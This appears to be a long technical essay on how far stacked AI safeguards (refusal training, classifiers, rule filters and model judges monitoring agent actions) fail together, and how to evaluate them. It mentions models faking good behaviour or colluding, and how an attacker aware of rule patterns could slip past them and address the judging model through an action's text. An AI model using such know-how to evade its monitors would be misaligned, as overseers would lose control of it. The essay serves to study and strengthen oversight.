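At least two of the 27 programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reanalyzes the data, gives 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

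The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, which suggests that they didn't arise just because classmates had learned the same bad habits. Some came from subtle points of geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave very similar answers, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict.

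The paper started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had not tested the method properly. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) describes a development process with diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules to isolate the teams from each other. He conjectured that this process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In his own group's study of six programs, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

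Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). They pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments that had published failure rates. They also objected to counting identical faults, because programs that fail on the same input can defeat a vote even when their faults differ. In their data, quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, had caused failures on the same input. Avizienis's group had not tested for independence. A NASA study of 20 programs, which used a closely related development process and had one of the critics on the team, did test for it and also rejected independence.

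Knight and Leveson have the stronger case in this argument, and their point about faults also applies to safeguards. If a refusal-trained model misses an attack because of its wording and a classifier misses the same attack because of its length, the attack still gets through. Knight and Leveson conceded that their result applied to one program and might not extend to others.

They never claimed that redundancy was useless, although people often read them that way. According to figures in their reply, a single version failed on average 7 times in 10,000 inputs, and a group of three failed 0.4 times. That is a seventeenfold improvement, even though the versions' failures were clearly correlated.

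Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the 200 screening tests. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

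Varying the programming language seems to have added very little diversity. Shape of Code counted the inputs that caused coincident failures within each language and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Only 429 inputs caused coincident failures in the whole experiment, so these must be almost entirely the same inputs. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had attributed such failures to the programmers' misunderstandings, not to the specification. Two differently built classifiers that work from the same written definition of harm could similarly fail on the same cases if the definition is unclear about them.

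### Shared failure modes among alignment techniques

Nobody can run a million tests on safety techniques for AI systems that don't exist yet. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to assess the overlap by argument instead. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers
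- the same method with ratings from another AI system
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model
- debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge
- representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker systems and trains a stronger system on the result
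- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals

They then listed seven conditions under which a technique might fail: developers are unwilling to pay for safety; capabilities jump suddenly; a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour; several AI systems collude; narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly; judging work is no easier than doing it; and a model applies its safety training to new situations in dangerous ways.

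For each of the 49 combinations of technique and condition, Dung and Mai used the literature and their own reasoning to judge (yes, no or unclear) whether the technique would have a non-negligible chance of failing. They found that the two kinds of feedback training and weak-to-strong generalisation share almost all their failure modes, since all three fit into the standard way of training language models. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In their view, debate can expose a model that fakes good behaviour, which representation engineering may not, while representation engineering does not require systems to refrain from colluding. They conclude that relying on current techniques alone is risky, and that a technique that fails under different conditions from the others may deserve more research than a more reliable one that fails when they do.

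Some of their verdicts are hard to reconcile. They describe iterated amplification as vulnerable to faked good behaviour and collusion, costly, and liable to generalise badly. Despite listing these four failure modes, they later rank it as one of the two techniques with the fewest.

A table like this could not yield a joint miss rate even if it were perfectly consistent. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, it shows roughly which conditions are hard for which technique, but not how often each condition arises or how often each technique then fails. Suppose two techniques share a condition that arises 10% of the time, and they fail independently when it does. If each fails in 91% of those cases, that condition alone gives a joint miss rate of 8.3%, as in the worked example. If each fails in 5% of them, it contributes 0.025%. Both pairs would get the same marks in the table. Dung and Mai call the analysis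 exploratory, and it is most useful for deciding which pairs are worth testing.

### Can an extra layer make things worse?

As the previous section showed, a layer that only blocks attempts may add no protection but cannot reduce it. An extra layer can reduce protection only if it changes how decisions are made or how the other layers work.

Eckhardt and Lee show that adding versions to a majority vote makes a wrong result more likely on inputs where more than half of all possible versions fail. If three AI judges each independently miss a certain kind of attack 60% of the time, their majority vote will miss it 65% of the time. A stack that stops an attempt whenever any one judge objects avoids this problem but produces more false refusals.

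The political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader case against redundancy in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 11 attacks, experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities, and Sagan gave three reasons why that might backfire. First, each new guard might be an insider who helps the attackers, and a single insider can defeat all the other guards, which makes this a common-cause error. Second, guards may shirk if they assume a colleague will respond. Third, an organisation that feels better protected may become overconfident and take risks it would otherwise avoid.

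Something similar could happen with AI safeguards. A human reviewer might approve whatever the classifier has passed, or a developer might relax a model's refusal training because a filter now stands behind it. The more the layers' misses overlap, the less the primary safeguard can weaken before the pair performs worse than the original primary alone. In the difficulty example, the second layer misses 83% of what the first one misses. If that share stays the same, the pair becomes worse than the original primary once the primary's miss rate rises from 10% to just over 12%. If the second layer missed only 10% of the primary's misses, as independence predicts, the primary could get several times worse and the pair would still miss less than the original primary did alone.

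Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that it is wrong to treat guards like independent machine parts, and added reasons of his own, such as hasty hiring and fatigue from longer hours. But he showed that Sagan's figures for shirking depend heavily on how much each additional guard is assumed to reduce the others' effectiveness. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, protection peaks at 84% with two guards and drops to zero with six. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. Protection then rises to about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. With a 5% reduction, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there across the range he plotted.

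Larger groups can also make each member more effective. Bunn cites guards who said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. They might stand and fight if there were more of them. A bigger force can also assign two people to every critical task, so that no insider acts alone. If three attackers arrive, one traitor is a disaster for a force of five guards but probably not for a force of twenty.

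Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in a generic security system. In the simulation, common-cause error could make extra guards counterproductive. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-cause problem worse, while overconfidence did not make the system backfire. A simulation can only show what its assumptions imply, and Bunn noted that no public data existed on how strong these effects really were. He proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already had to undergo. Independent teams would design the exercises, because guards would be unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk.

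## Comparing a system with and without the added safeguard

Bunn wanted to use mock attacks to settle the argument about nuclear guards, and people who evaluate AI safeguards use a similar method. They attack a system with the added layer off, attack it again with the layer on, and compare the success rates. Their conclusions depend on which versions of the system they test and which effects they attribute to the layer.

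### Which versions of the system to run

Two safeguards make four possible systems: neither safeguard, the primary alone, the added layer alone, and both. An add-on comparison tests the system with the primary alone and the system with both. The difference between their results is the protection the layer adds, and knowing it is enough to decide whether to install the layer.

A removal study, which machine-learning researchers call an ablation, starts with the full stack of safeguards and switches off one at a time. With only two safeguards, removing the added one gives the same comparison as adding it, but in larger stacks the results can differ. Suppose refusal training lets 10% of attacks through, and a request classifier and an answer classifier each cut this to 2% by stopping exactly the same attacks. Adding either classifier to the trained model lowers the attack success rate by 8 percentage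 points, but removing either from the full stack changes nothing. A removal study would make both look useless, although removing both would raise the success rate from 2% to 10%.

An evaluator needs all four systems in the full two-by-two design to test whether the safeguards' effects are additive, because the test compares the combined effect with the sum of the two separate effects. In the earlier example, the success rates were 40% undefended, 20% with the primary alone, 30% with the added layer alone and 13% with both. If the evaluator had never run the added layer alone, they would know that out of 1,000 attempts, the primary stops 200 of the 400 that would otherwise succeed and the added layer stops 70 of the remaining 200. They would not know how many of the primary's 200 the added layer would also have stopped. The success rate with the added layer alone could be anywhere from 33%,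 if it would have stopped none of them, to 13%, if it would have stopped all of them. At 33%, the effects would be exactly additive. At 13%, the added layer would remove 27 percentage points alone but only 7 behind the primary.

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, came close to a two-by-two. An automated scanner found 40 problems in a mock AI service without defences, 25 with a filter for suspicious phrases, 6 with limits on usage, and none with the full stack. The full stack also had two controls that the other versions lacked, so it was not the plain combination of filter and limits. But Maiorano's breakdown by type of problem gives a good idea of the missing result. The 6 problems that remained under the usage limits all concerned unprotected tools, and the phrase filter alone did nothing about those. Together, the two would presumably have left the same 6. The filter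 therefore removed 15 problems by itself but would have added nothing behind the limits. (The limits probably worked in part by cutting off the scanner's rapid requests, so a slower attacker might well fare differently.)

Many evaluations report only how well each layer works alone. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) scored 15 defences, mostly one at a time. On its main test set, the open model Vicuna refused 63.7% of malicious prompts by itself, and a simple classifier that looks at individual words flagged 61.8%. Based on these scores alone, adding the classifier behind Vicuna could catch all of the 36.3% that Vicuna missed, or none of them.

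### Pairing attempts and counting the changes

Evaluators can measure the added safeguard's effect more precisely by using the same attempts with and without it. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that some prompts are harder than others for any version of a system, so the two sets of results tend to be correlated, and taking the difference prompt by prompt cancels much of the shared variation. If both sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

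McNemar's test applies this idea to outcomes that are either success or failure. Let b be the number of attempts that succeed only without the added layer, and c the number that succeed only with it. The estimated added protection is

(b − c) / number of attempts

The test uses only the attempts whose outcomes differed between the two arms. If the layer made no difference, each of these attempts would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. The p-value is therefore the chance that b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c. In the first section's example of 1,000 attempts, b is 40 and c is 0, so the p-value is about two in a trillion. If every change goes in the same direction, six changes are enough to bring the p-value below the usual 5% threshold.

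A layer that only blocks cannot make an attack succeed, so no attack should succeed only when the layer is present, and c should be 0. If it isn't, something else changed between the runs. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured such changes by repeating identical runs of 100 prompts on five models, with settings meant to remove randomness from the answers. The overall success rate never moved by more than 7 points, but up to 28 of the 100 individual verdicts flipped. Even when one model gave the same 100 answers both times, the automated judge reversed between 3 and 7 of its verdicts.

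If a layer only screens answers, evaluators can avoid the noise from generating new ones by saving each answer, judging it once, and then checking whether the layer would have blocked it. A layer that changes what the model sees or writes requires new answers, so it helps to run each prompt several times with and without the layer. Miller splits the variance of a success rate into differences between prompts and randomness within each prompt. Averaging K answers per prompt divides only the variance from randomness by K. If the prompts' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, two answers per prompt cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more answers can't cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls randomness, just to reduce noise. Doing so can turn a prompt that succeeds 60% of the time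 into one that always succeeds, which means the evaluator is measuring a different system.

Repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent attempts. Suppose an evaluator tries 100 prompts 50 times each, and any two results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent attempts is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of results, m the number per prompt and ρ the correlation. The 5,000 results are worth only about 196 independent ones. Paraphrases raise the same problem: Maiorano tested 300 reworded attacks, but they came from 60 originals.

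Ignoring these clusters makes results look far more certain than they are. Miller found that the correct standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026) as finding that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors 40 to 60% too small. One remedy is to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole prompts, each with all its answers. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this automatically.

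When no attack succeeds, the results still put an upper limit on the true success rate, p. The chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three, so 300 independent attempts with no successes give a limit of about 1%. Six prompts tried 50 times each would not justify the same claim. Maiorano's ten repetitions of the whole scan added no information, since they all gave identical counts. With only 17 distinct probes, an exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 16% for the full stack, and even that assumes the probes are a random sample of possible attacks.

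### Looking where the primary safeguard fails

If the added layer can only block, it adds protection only by stopping attempts that the primary safeguard misses. An evaluator can therefore run the primary safeguard on every attempt and the added layer only on those that get through.

Only attempts that get past the primary safeguard show whether the added layer helps, and a good primary lets few through. If it misses 2% of 5,000 attempts, the evaluator has 100 informative cases. If the added layer stops 40 of these, it adds 0.8 percentage points of protection (2% × 40%), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 1.05. This assumes the same attempts are used to test the system with and without the added layer. Using a different set of 5,000 for each arm would widen the interval to about 0.3 to 1.3, and matching the paired precision would take four times as many attempts per arm. If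 the primary missed only 0.1%, finding 100 informative cases would take 100,000 attempts.

Evaluators can find more misses by testing more of the kinds of attack that the primary handles badly. Suppose one family of attacks makes up 5% of the attempts expected in real use, and the primary misses 30% of it but only 0.5% of everything else. The evaluator devotes a fifth of the test to this family:

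| | Expected share in use | Attempts tested | Primary misses | Added layer stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult family | 5% | 1,000 | 300 | 120 |
| All other attacks | 95% | 4,000 | 20 | 10 |

The test produces 320 informative cases, compared with about 99 if the attacks had appeared in their natural proportions. But the raw result, 130 stops in 5,000 attempts or 2.6 points, overstates the protection because difficult attacks are overrepresented. To correct this, the evaluator weights the added protection in each group by the group's expected share of attacks: 5% × 12% + 95% × 0.25%, or 0.84 points. Although oversampling triples the number of informative cases, it narrows the margin of error by only about a quarter, because much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 10 stops in the larger group. The weights are a forecast of what attackers will do, and attackers who discover the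 difficult family will probably use it more.

If the added layer might do more than block attempts, for example by rewriting prompts, the evaluator also has to check some of the attempts that the primary safeguard stopped. In the 5,000-attempt example there are 4,900 of these, so each attempt in a random sample of 100 represents 49. A single success in the sample would add almost one point to the estimated success rate, which would more than cancel the 0.8-point gain. Even with no successes, the rule of three would allow for an increase of nearly 3 points, so a sample of 100 is far too small to rule out net harm.

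### Anthropic's comparison of four systems

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported a partial comparison of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They paid outside testers to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by safety training, a request classifier and an answer classifier. They then took a random tenth of the testers' queries and measured how often these succeeded against four versions of the system. A query counted as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safety training.

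| System | Attack success rate | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safety training | about 16% | | |
| With safety training | about 14% | 2 | 13% |
| Request classifier added | 2% | 12 | 86% |
| Answer classifier added | 0.5% | 1.5 | 75% |

The request classifier ranks first on both measures. Safety training ranks above the answer classifier in percentage points but far below it in relative terms, because 16% of attempts reached safety training and only 2% reached the answer classifier.

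The percentage-point reductions also depend on how many queries would have failed anyway. About 84% of these queries failed even without safety training. Sharma and colleagues think this was probably because testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. Queries that fail without safety training cannot show any protection. If the researchers had removed them, and if no attack succeeded only against a better-defended version, the four success rates would have been about 100%, 88%, 13% and 3%. Safety training would then have lowered the success rate by 12 points instead of 2, with the same relative reduction.

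They did remove duds in a separate test of newer classifiers on questions about chemical weapons. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the safety-trained model and less than 5% of the time with both classifiers added. (The paper also says that the safety-trained model blocked 14% of these attacks, which is easy to confuse with the 14% success rate in the table.)

The testers wrote the queries to get past all the safeguards together, so many were probably phrased more innocently than a typical attack on a model without classifiers. Safety training might do better against blunter requests.

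Three safeguards can form eight different systems, and the comparison includes four. It leaves out safety training with only the answer classifier, and every system with classifiers but no safety training. If the classifiers only block, adding the answer classifier alone to safety training could have reduced the 14% success rate to anything between 12.5% and 0.5%. The rate would be 12.5% if the two classifiers stop entirely different attacks, and 0.5% if the answer classifier also stops everything the request classifier does. In theَلatter case, the request classifier would add nothing behind the answer classifier, even though in the table it lowers the success rate by 12 points.

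Cunningham and colleagues compared the 2026 successor system with the previous generation of classifiers by measuring how often testers found a "high-risk vulnerability", meaning an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the previous generation (0.019 per thousand) and one in about 198,000 queries to the new production system (0.005 per thousand). The systems guarded different models, and the target questions and payments also changed. No test was run with the classifiers switched off, so the figures compare whole systems and cannot be used to measure how much protection the classifiers added to refusal training.

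The vulnerability counts are also small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and queries were independent, the new one would do at least this much better by chance about 15% of the time. The lower rate is encouraging, particularly because the one successful attack took 30 hours to find, but it is weak evidence of a fourfold improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues provide a more useful test of individual components. On about 7,000 stored exchanges, they compared a probe, a small classifier and the two combined, with each set to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations. The combination let through fewer attacks than either component alone. The researchers used the test data to choose how much weight to give each component, which inflates the result, though equal weights worked almost as well. Because the combination averages the two scores, a low score from one component can let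 through an exchange that the other would have blocked. Testing the combination only on attacks that one component missed would therefore overlook some of its failures.

### Refusals credited and harm prevented

When a defended system refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from the added layer or from the model itself. Zhang and colleagues counted the two separately for WildGuard, a classifier that screens text before it reaches the model. They could do this because when WildGuard blocks a prompt, the user gets a fixed message and the model never answers. They used two models that accept both text and images, and 100 harmful prompts in each condition.

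| What the guard read | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share of refusals | Fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | all | 0% | 1 point |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% | 9–20 points |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% | 38–59 points |

An attacker can create either of the first two conditions. The last one exists only in a laboratory, because a deployed guard has no access to the plain request behind the disguised one. An evaluator can create it by accident, since test software often stores the two requests together. In this study, that mistake made WildGuard look between two and a half and six times as protective as it was. ECSO, a defence in which the model checks and rewrites its own answers, did worse. It cut attack success by 8 to 38 points when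 given the plain request, but when given only what the attacker sent, none of the four changes was statistically significant.

The guard's share of refusals is also a poor measure of the harm it prevented, as Zhang and colleagues stress. Llama Guard 3, another text classifier, blocked 81 of 100 plainly worded requests to each of the two models. On Pixtral this prevented 36 successful attacks, cutting the success rate from 45% to 9%. On InternVL3 it prevented none, and the rate was 5% with or without the guard, because that model already refused nearly everything the guard blocked.

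Even the measured reductions contain some noise. WildGuard's smallest reduction in attack success on disguised requests, from 57% to 48%, was not significant on McNemar's test. But if the guard's blocks had been the only difference between the two runs, nine attacks would have changed from success to failure and none the other way, and the p-value would have been 0.004. Some attacks must therefore have succeeded only with the guard on, which a guard that only blocks cannot cause. The model's answers or the judge's verdicts probably varied between runs. Applying the guard to saved answers would have avoided this.

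A classifier that checks an answer as the model writes it may also stop it too late, after the user has seen harmful text. Sharma and colleagues cut off about 10,000 answers at the point where their classifier would have stopped them, and found that the visible part was already harmful in 1.17% of attacks. Counting every interrupted answer as prevented harm would therefore overstate the classifier's benefit.

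### Credit depends on order

WildGuard is credited with every request that both it and the model would have refused, because it comes first. If the model came first, those refusals would count as the model's. Order also affects how reductions in success rate are divided. In the example with rates of 40%, 20%, 30% and 13%, the primary safeguard lowers the rate by 20 points if it comes first, and the added one lowers it by another 7. In the other order, the added safeguard lowers it by 10 points and the primary by 17. The total is 27 points in either order.

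One way to divide the credit without choosing an order is to average each safeguard's contribution over all possible orders. This average is called the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. In the example, the primary safeguard gets (20 + 17) / 2, or 18.5 points, and the added safeguard gets (10 + 7) / 2, or 8.5. The values always add up to the total reduction, and a safeguard that never makes a difference gets zero.

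Shapley values require results for every combination of layers, so Anthropic's four systems are not enough to calculate them. Even if every system includes safety training, the answer classifier's value could range from 1.5 to 7.5 points, depending on the result for the missing system. The request classifier's value would fall from 12 to 6 points as the answer classifier's rose. The answer classifier might therefore deserve more credit than the request classifier, although it appears to do much less in the table. Five safeguards would require 32 systems, some of them artificial. For example, a classifier built to review only what a probe has flagged has no natural way to work alone.

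Averaging over the orders in which safeguards could be added is useful for dividing credit among the teams that built a finished stack, but it does not show whether the next layer is worth installing. A developer who already has the primary safeguard gains 7 points from the added one, not the average of 8.5. The difference can be much larger when layers overlap. If two identical filters each remove 20 points alone and 20 together, each has a Shapley value of 10, but a developer who already runs one gains nothing from installing the other.

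## Counting joint failures on fixed sets of harmful actions

If each safeguard only allows or blocks, an evaluator can calculate the miss rate of any combination without building it. The evaluator runs each safeguard once on the same set of harmful cases and records which cases it misses. A stack misses a case only if every layer misses it, so five runs are enough to cover all 32 systems that five safeguards can form. This method requires all the layers to judge the same input, so it doesn't work if one layer rewrites what another reads.

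### Five layers on the same actions

Yang used this design to test layers that check what an AI agent is about to do. The test set has 1,119 proposed actions, including commands, database operations and changes to cloud accounts. Only the 560 actions harmful enough to block count towards misses. Another 180 deserve only a warning, and 379 are harmless. The layers were Yang's rule filter of 174 text patterns and four language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

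Yang hid each action's written description from the models because 126 of the 560 descriptions contained a word that gave away the threat, which would make a layer look better than it is. In a separate check, a DeepSeek model missed 7 of 87 harmful actions without the descriptions and none with them.

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions (10.5%). If they had failed independently, they would have shared about 6 misses (1.1%), but they shared 29 (5.2%). The rule filter missed 75 (13.4%) and shared 7 of those misses with Opus (1.3%), close to the 8 (1.4%) expected if they failed independently. So if Opus is the primary safeguard, adding the rule filter catches 52 of the 59 actions Opus missed, while adding Haiku catches only 30, even though Haiku missed fewer harmful actions than the filter.

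### Actions sent to a person

Each layer could also send an action to a person for review. In the figures above, such an action counts as stopped, which is reasonable only if a reviewer exists and makes the right decision. Yang therefore repeated every calculation with a strict count, in which sending a harmful action for review counts as a miss.

| Layer | Harmful actions let through | Sent for review | Miss rate, lenient count | Miss rate, strict count |
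|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule filter | 75 | 3 | 13.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 47 | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Haiku | 59 | 17 | 10.5% | 13.6% |
| Opus | 59 | 2 | 10.5% | 10.9% |
| Sonnet | 95 | 12 | 17.0% | 19.1% |

GPT-5.5 looks seven times as accurate as Opus on the lenient count, but only slightly better on the strict one. Its real miss rate would depend on the reviewers. If they stopped 80% of the harmful actions it sent them, about 17 of the 560 (3.1%) would get through.

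Five conclusions changed with the counting rule, and in each case the lenient count made GPT-5.5 look better. On the strict count, GPT-5.5 was an ordinary model instead of by far the most accurate, and its misses no longer looked less correlated with the other models' misses. When added to the three Anthropic models, it caught 13 additional actions instead of 21. The apparent benefit of mixing models from different companies fell by about half. On the largest collection of actions, pairs that included the rule filter were significantly better than pairs of models in all 12 comparisons, up from 6 on the lenient count. Yang calls all five changes reversals, although some are only changes of degree.

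### Overlap among models and between models and rules

The next table shows how many harmful actions each pair missed together on the strict count. The number in brackets is what independence predicts.

| | GPT-5.5 | Haiku | Opus | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule filter | 10 (8) | 14 (11) | 7 (8) | 14 (15) |
| GPT-5.5 | | 31 (7) | 27 (6) | 32 (11) |
| Haiku | | | 35 (8) | 52 (15) |
| Opus | | | | 53 (12) |

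Every pair of models shared at least three times as many misses as they would have if they failed independently, while the rule filter and each model shared about as many as independence predicts. In multiplication-equivalent layers (the number of independent layers that would miss as many actions), two models were worth 1.22 to 1.44, all four models together only 1.65, and the rule filter with one model 1.86 to 2.09. If the misses had overlapped completely, two models would have been worth 1.02 to 1.17, and the rule filter with one model 1.01 to 1.09.

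Using models from different companies helped little. When Yang paired the DeepSeek model with each of the other four, the pairs were equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

The pattern was more stable than the miss rates. In a repeat of the test, an older version of Sonnet let through 21 harmful actions, compared with 95 for the newer one. Pairs of models were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and pairs that included the rule filter were worth 1.88 to 2.18. Model versions can also change without warning. In 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to Opus, an older version answered instead of the one he requested, and in 36 of these the switch was visible only in the log of model versions.

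Yang could not establish why the models' misses overlapped so much. To estimate how much case difficulty contributed, he scored each action by how many layers outside the pair missed it, then compared actions with similar scores. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which layers set the score and how he counted reviews. (Alotaibi and colleagues also could not explain the overlap among seven defences against jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model past its safety training.) He also found that disguised commands got past both models less often than other harmful actions did, although this comparison rests on very few joint misses.

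### Why accuracy did not predict contribution

On the strict count, the three Anthropic models together missed 32 harmful actions. GPT-5.5 stopped 90% of all harmful actions but only 13 of these 32 (41%). The rule filter stopped 86% of all harmful actions and 28 of the 32 (88%). Although the rule filter was less accurate overall, it added more than twice as much protection as GPT-5.5 because its chance of stopping an action hardly depended on whether the Anthropic models had missed it.

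The same reasoning explains why the cloud extension to the rules, mentioned in the first section, cut the rules' own misses by 20% without adding protection. Almost all the newly caught actions involved cloud services, and all four models had already caught all of these. Yang (2026) suggests why in *AgentTrust*. Some harmful actions contain telltale text, such as a command that makes private files public, which both rules and models can recognise. Others differ from harmless actions only in their purpose or destination. For example, the same command can send routine usage data to a company's own server or stolen data to an attacker. A text pattern that blocks the theft will often block the routine upload too.

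The extension raised the rules' accuracy across harmful and harmless actions in the cloud collection from 48% to 56%. It made no difference for databases, monitoring tools and software supply chains, where the verdict depends mostly on intent. Models did much better in these three categories, so more rules of this kind mainly duplicated what the models already did. The evidence comes from a single extension, and Yang warns against assuming that added rules are always redundant.

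The extension also reduced the number of equivalent layers, although the stack stopped the same actions as before. On the cloud collection, pairs of the rule filter and one model fell from 1.75–2.05 equivalent layers to 1.56–1.88. Because the filter had become more accurate, fewer joint misses would be expected if the two failed independently, but the actual number had not changed. Judged by this measure alone, the extension would seem to have weakened the stack.

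### Why finding no correlation does not establish independence

None of the rule filter's correlations with the four models was statistically significant, but this does not establish that rules and models fail independently. A non-significant result can occur either because there is no meaningful effect or because the data are too few or too variable to detect one (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*).

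Equivalence testing can tell these apart. The researcher first decides how large an effect must be to matter, and sets a lower and an upper bound. The researcher then tests whether the data rule out an effect below the lower bound and, separately, whether they rule out one above the upper bound. The researcher can claim equivalence only if both tests succeed. With a 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between the bounds. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) calls the result "undetermined" if the interval contains both "no effect" and one of the bounds.

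Yang measured the association between two layers with an odds ratio, which divides the odds that a model misses an action the rule filter missed by the odds that the model misses an action the filter caught. A ratio of 1 means no association. He set the bounds at 0.5 and 2, and none of the four pairs met them on the lenient count.

| Rule filter paired with | 90% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|
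| GPT-5.5 | 0.31 to 10.02 |
| Haiku | 0.56 to 2.32 |
| Opus | 0.37 to 1.79 |
| Sonnet | 0.36 to 1.35 |

With Haiku, for example, the upper limit of 2.32 corresponds to about 14 joint misses, compared with the 8 that independence predicts and the 9 that Yang observed. For three of the pairs, he had too little data to pass the test even if the odds ratio had been exactly 1. On the strict count, the interval for Sonnet fell inside the bounds, but the result was no longer significant after he corrected for testing four pairs. More data could settle this, but Lakens shows that halving the width of the bounds takes a sample roughly four times as large.

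Yang also tried a second criterion, a correlation between −0.30 and 0.30. All four pairs passed, but so did GPT-5.5 with Sonnet, whose odds ratio was 8.5. He had included pairs of models to check the criterion, and this result led him to reject it. That pair could not have exceeded the upper limit, because GPT-5.5 let through only 8 actions. Even if Sonnet had missed all 8, their correlation would have been at most 0.27.

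Combining the collections may also have hidden some correlation. The rule filter did worst on the cloud collection, where most of the models did best. When Yang compared actions only with others from the same collection, the odds ratios for the rule filter's pairs rose to between 1.7 and 4.0. These were not significant either, but they make complete independence less plausible than it appears from the combined figures.

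### Unfamiliar actions and deliberate evasion

The rule filter missed about 6% of harmful actions in two of the three collections, but the project had tuned the rules on one and added rules after failures on the other. On the cloud collection, which the rules were not designed to cover, the filter missed 46 of 87 harmful actions, or 53%. Even if a filter with this miss rate fails independently of a model, it lets through about half of what the model misses. On this collection, pairing a model with the rule filter did better than pairing two models in only one of 12 comparisons.

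Yang also tested the rule filter and three models on 558 risky commands from another team's test set. On the strict count, every layer missed most of them. The filter missed 431, and the models missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, pairs of the filter and a model scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 in the main test. Pairs of models scored 0.11 to 0.19. The filter and a model still overlapped less than two models did, but their misses no longer looked close to independent.

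None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the layers. Someone who knows the 174 patterns can write a harmful action that matches none of them, which leaves only the model to stop it. The attacker can also use the action's text to address the model, since the model reads that text.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Researchers also use panels of language models to grade answers, usually by majority vote, and have measured how much the models' errors overlap. They report this overlap as an effective number of judges, which is a different measure from the number of multiplication-equivalent layers.

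To derive it, score each judge 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a correct one. Suppose that k judges have the same error rate p, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of φ. Each score then has a variance of p(1 − p), and each pair of scores has a covariance of φp(1 − p). The variance of the sum of all the scores includes k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, since every pair counts twice:

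variance of the sum = p(1 − p) × [k + k(k − 1)φ]

Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average score:

variance of the average = p(1 − p) × [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k

With n independent judges, this variance would be p(1 − p) / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The previous section used this formula to discount repeated answers to the same prompt. If φ is positive, the effective number cannot exceed 1/φ, however many judges are on the panel.

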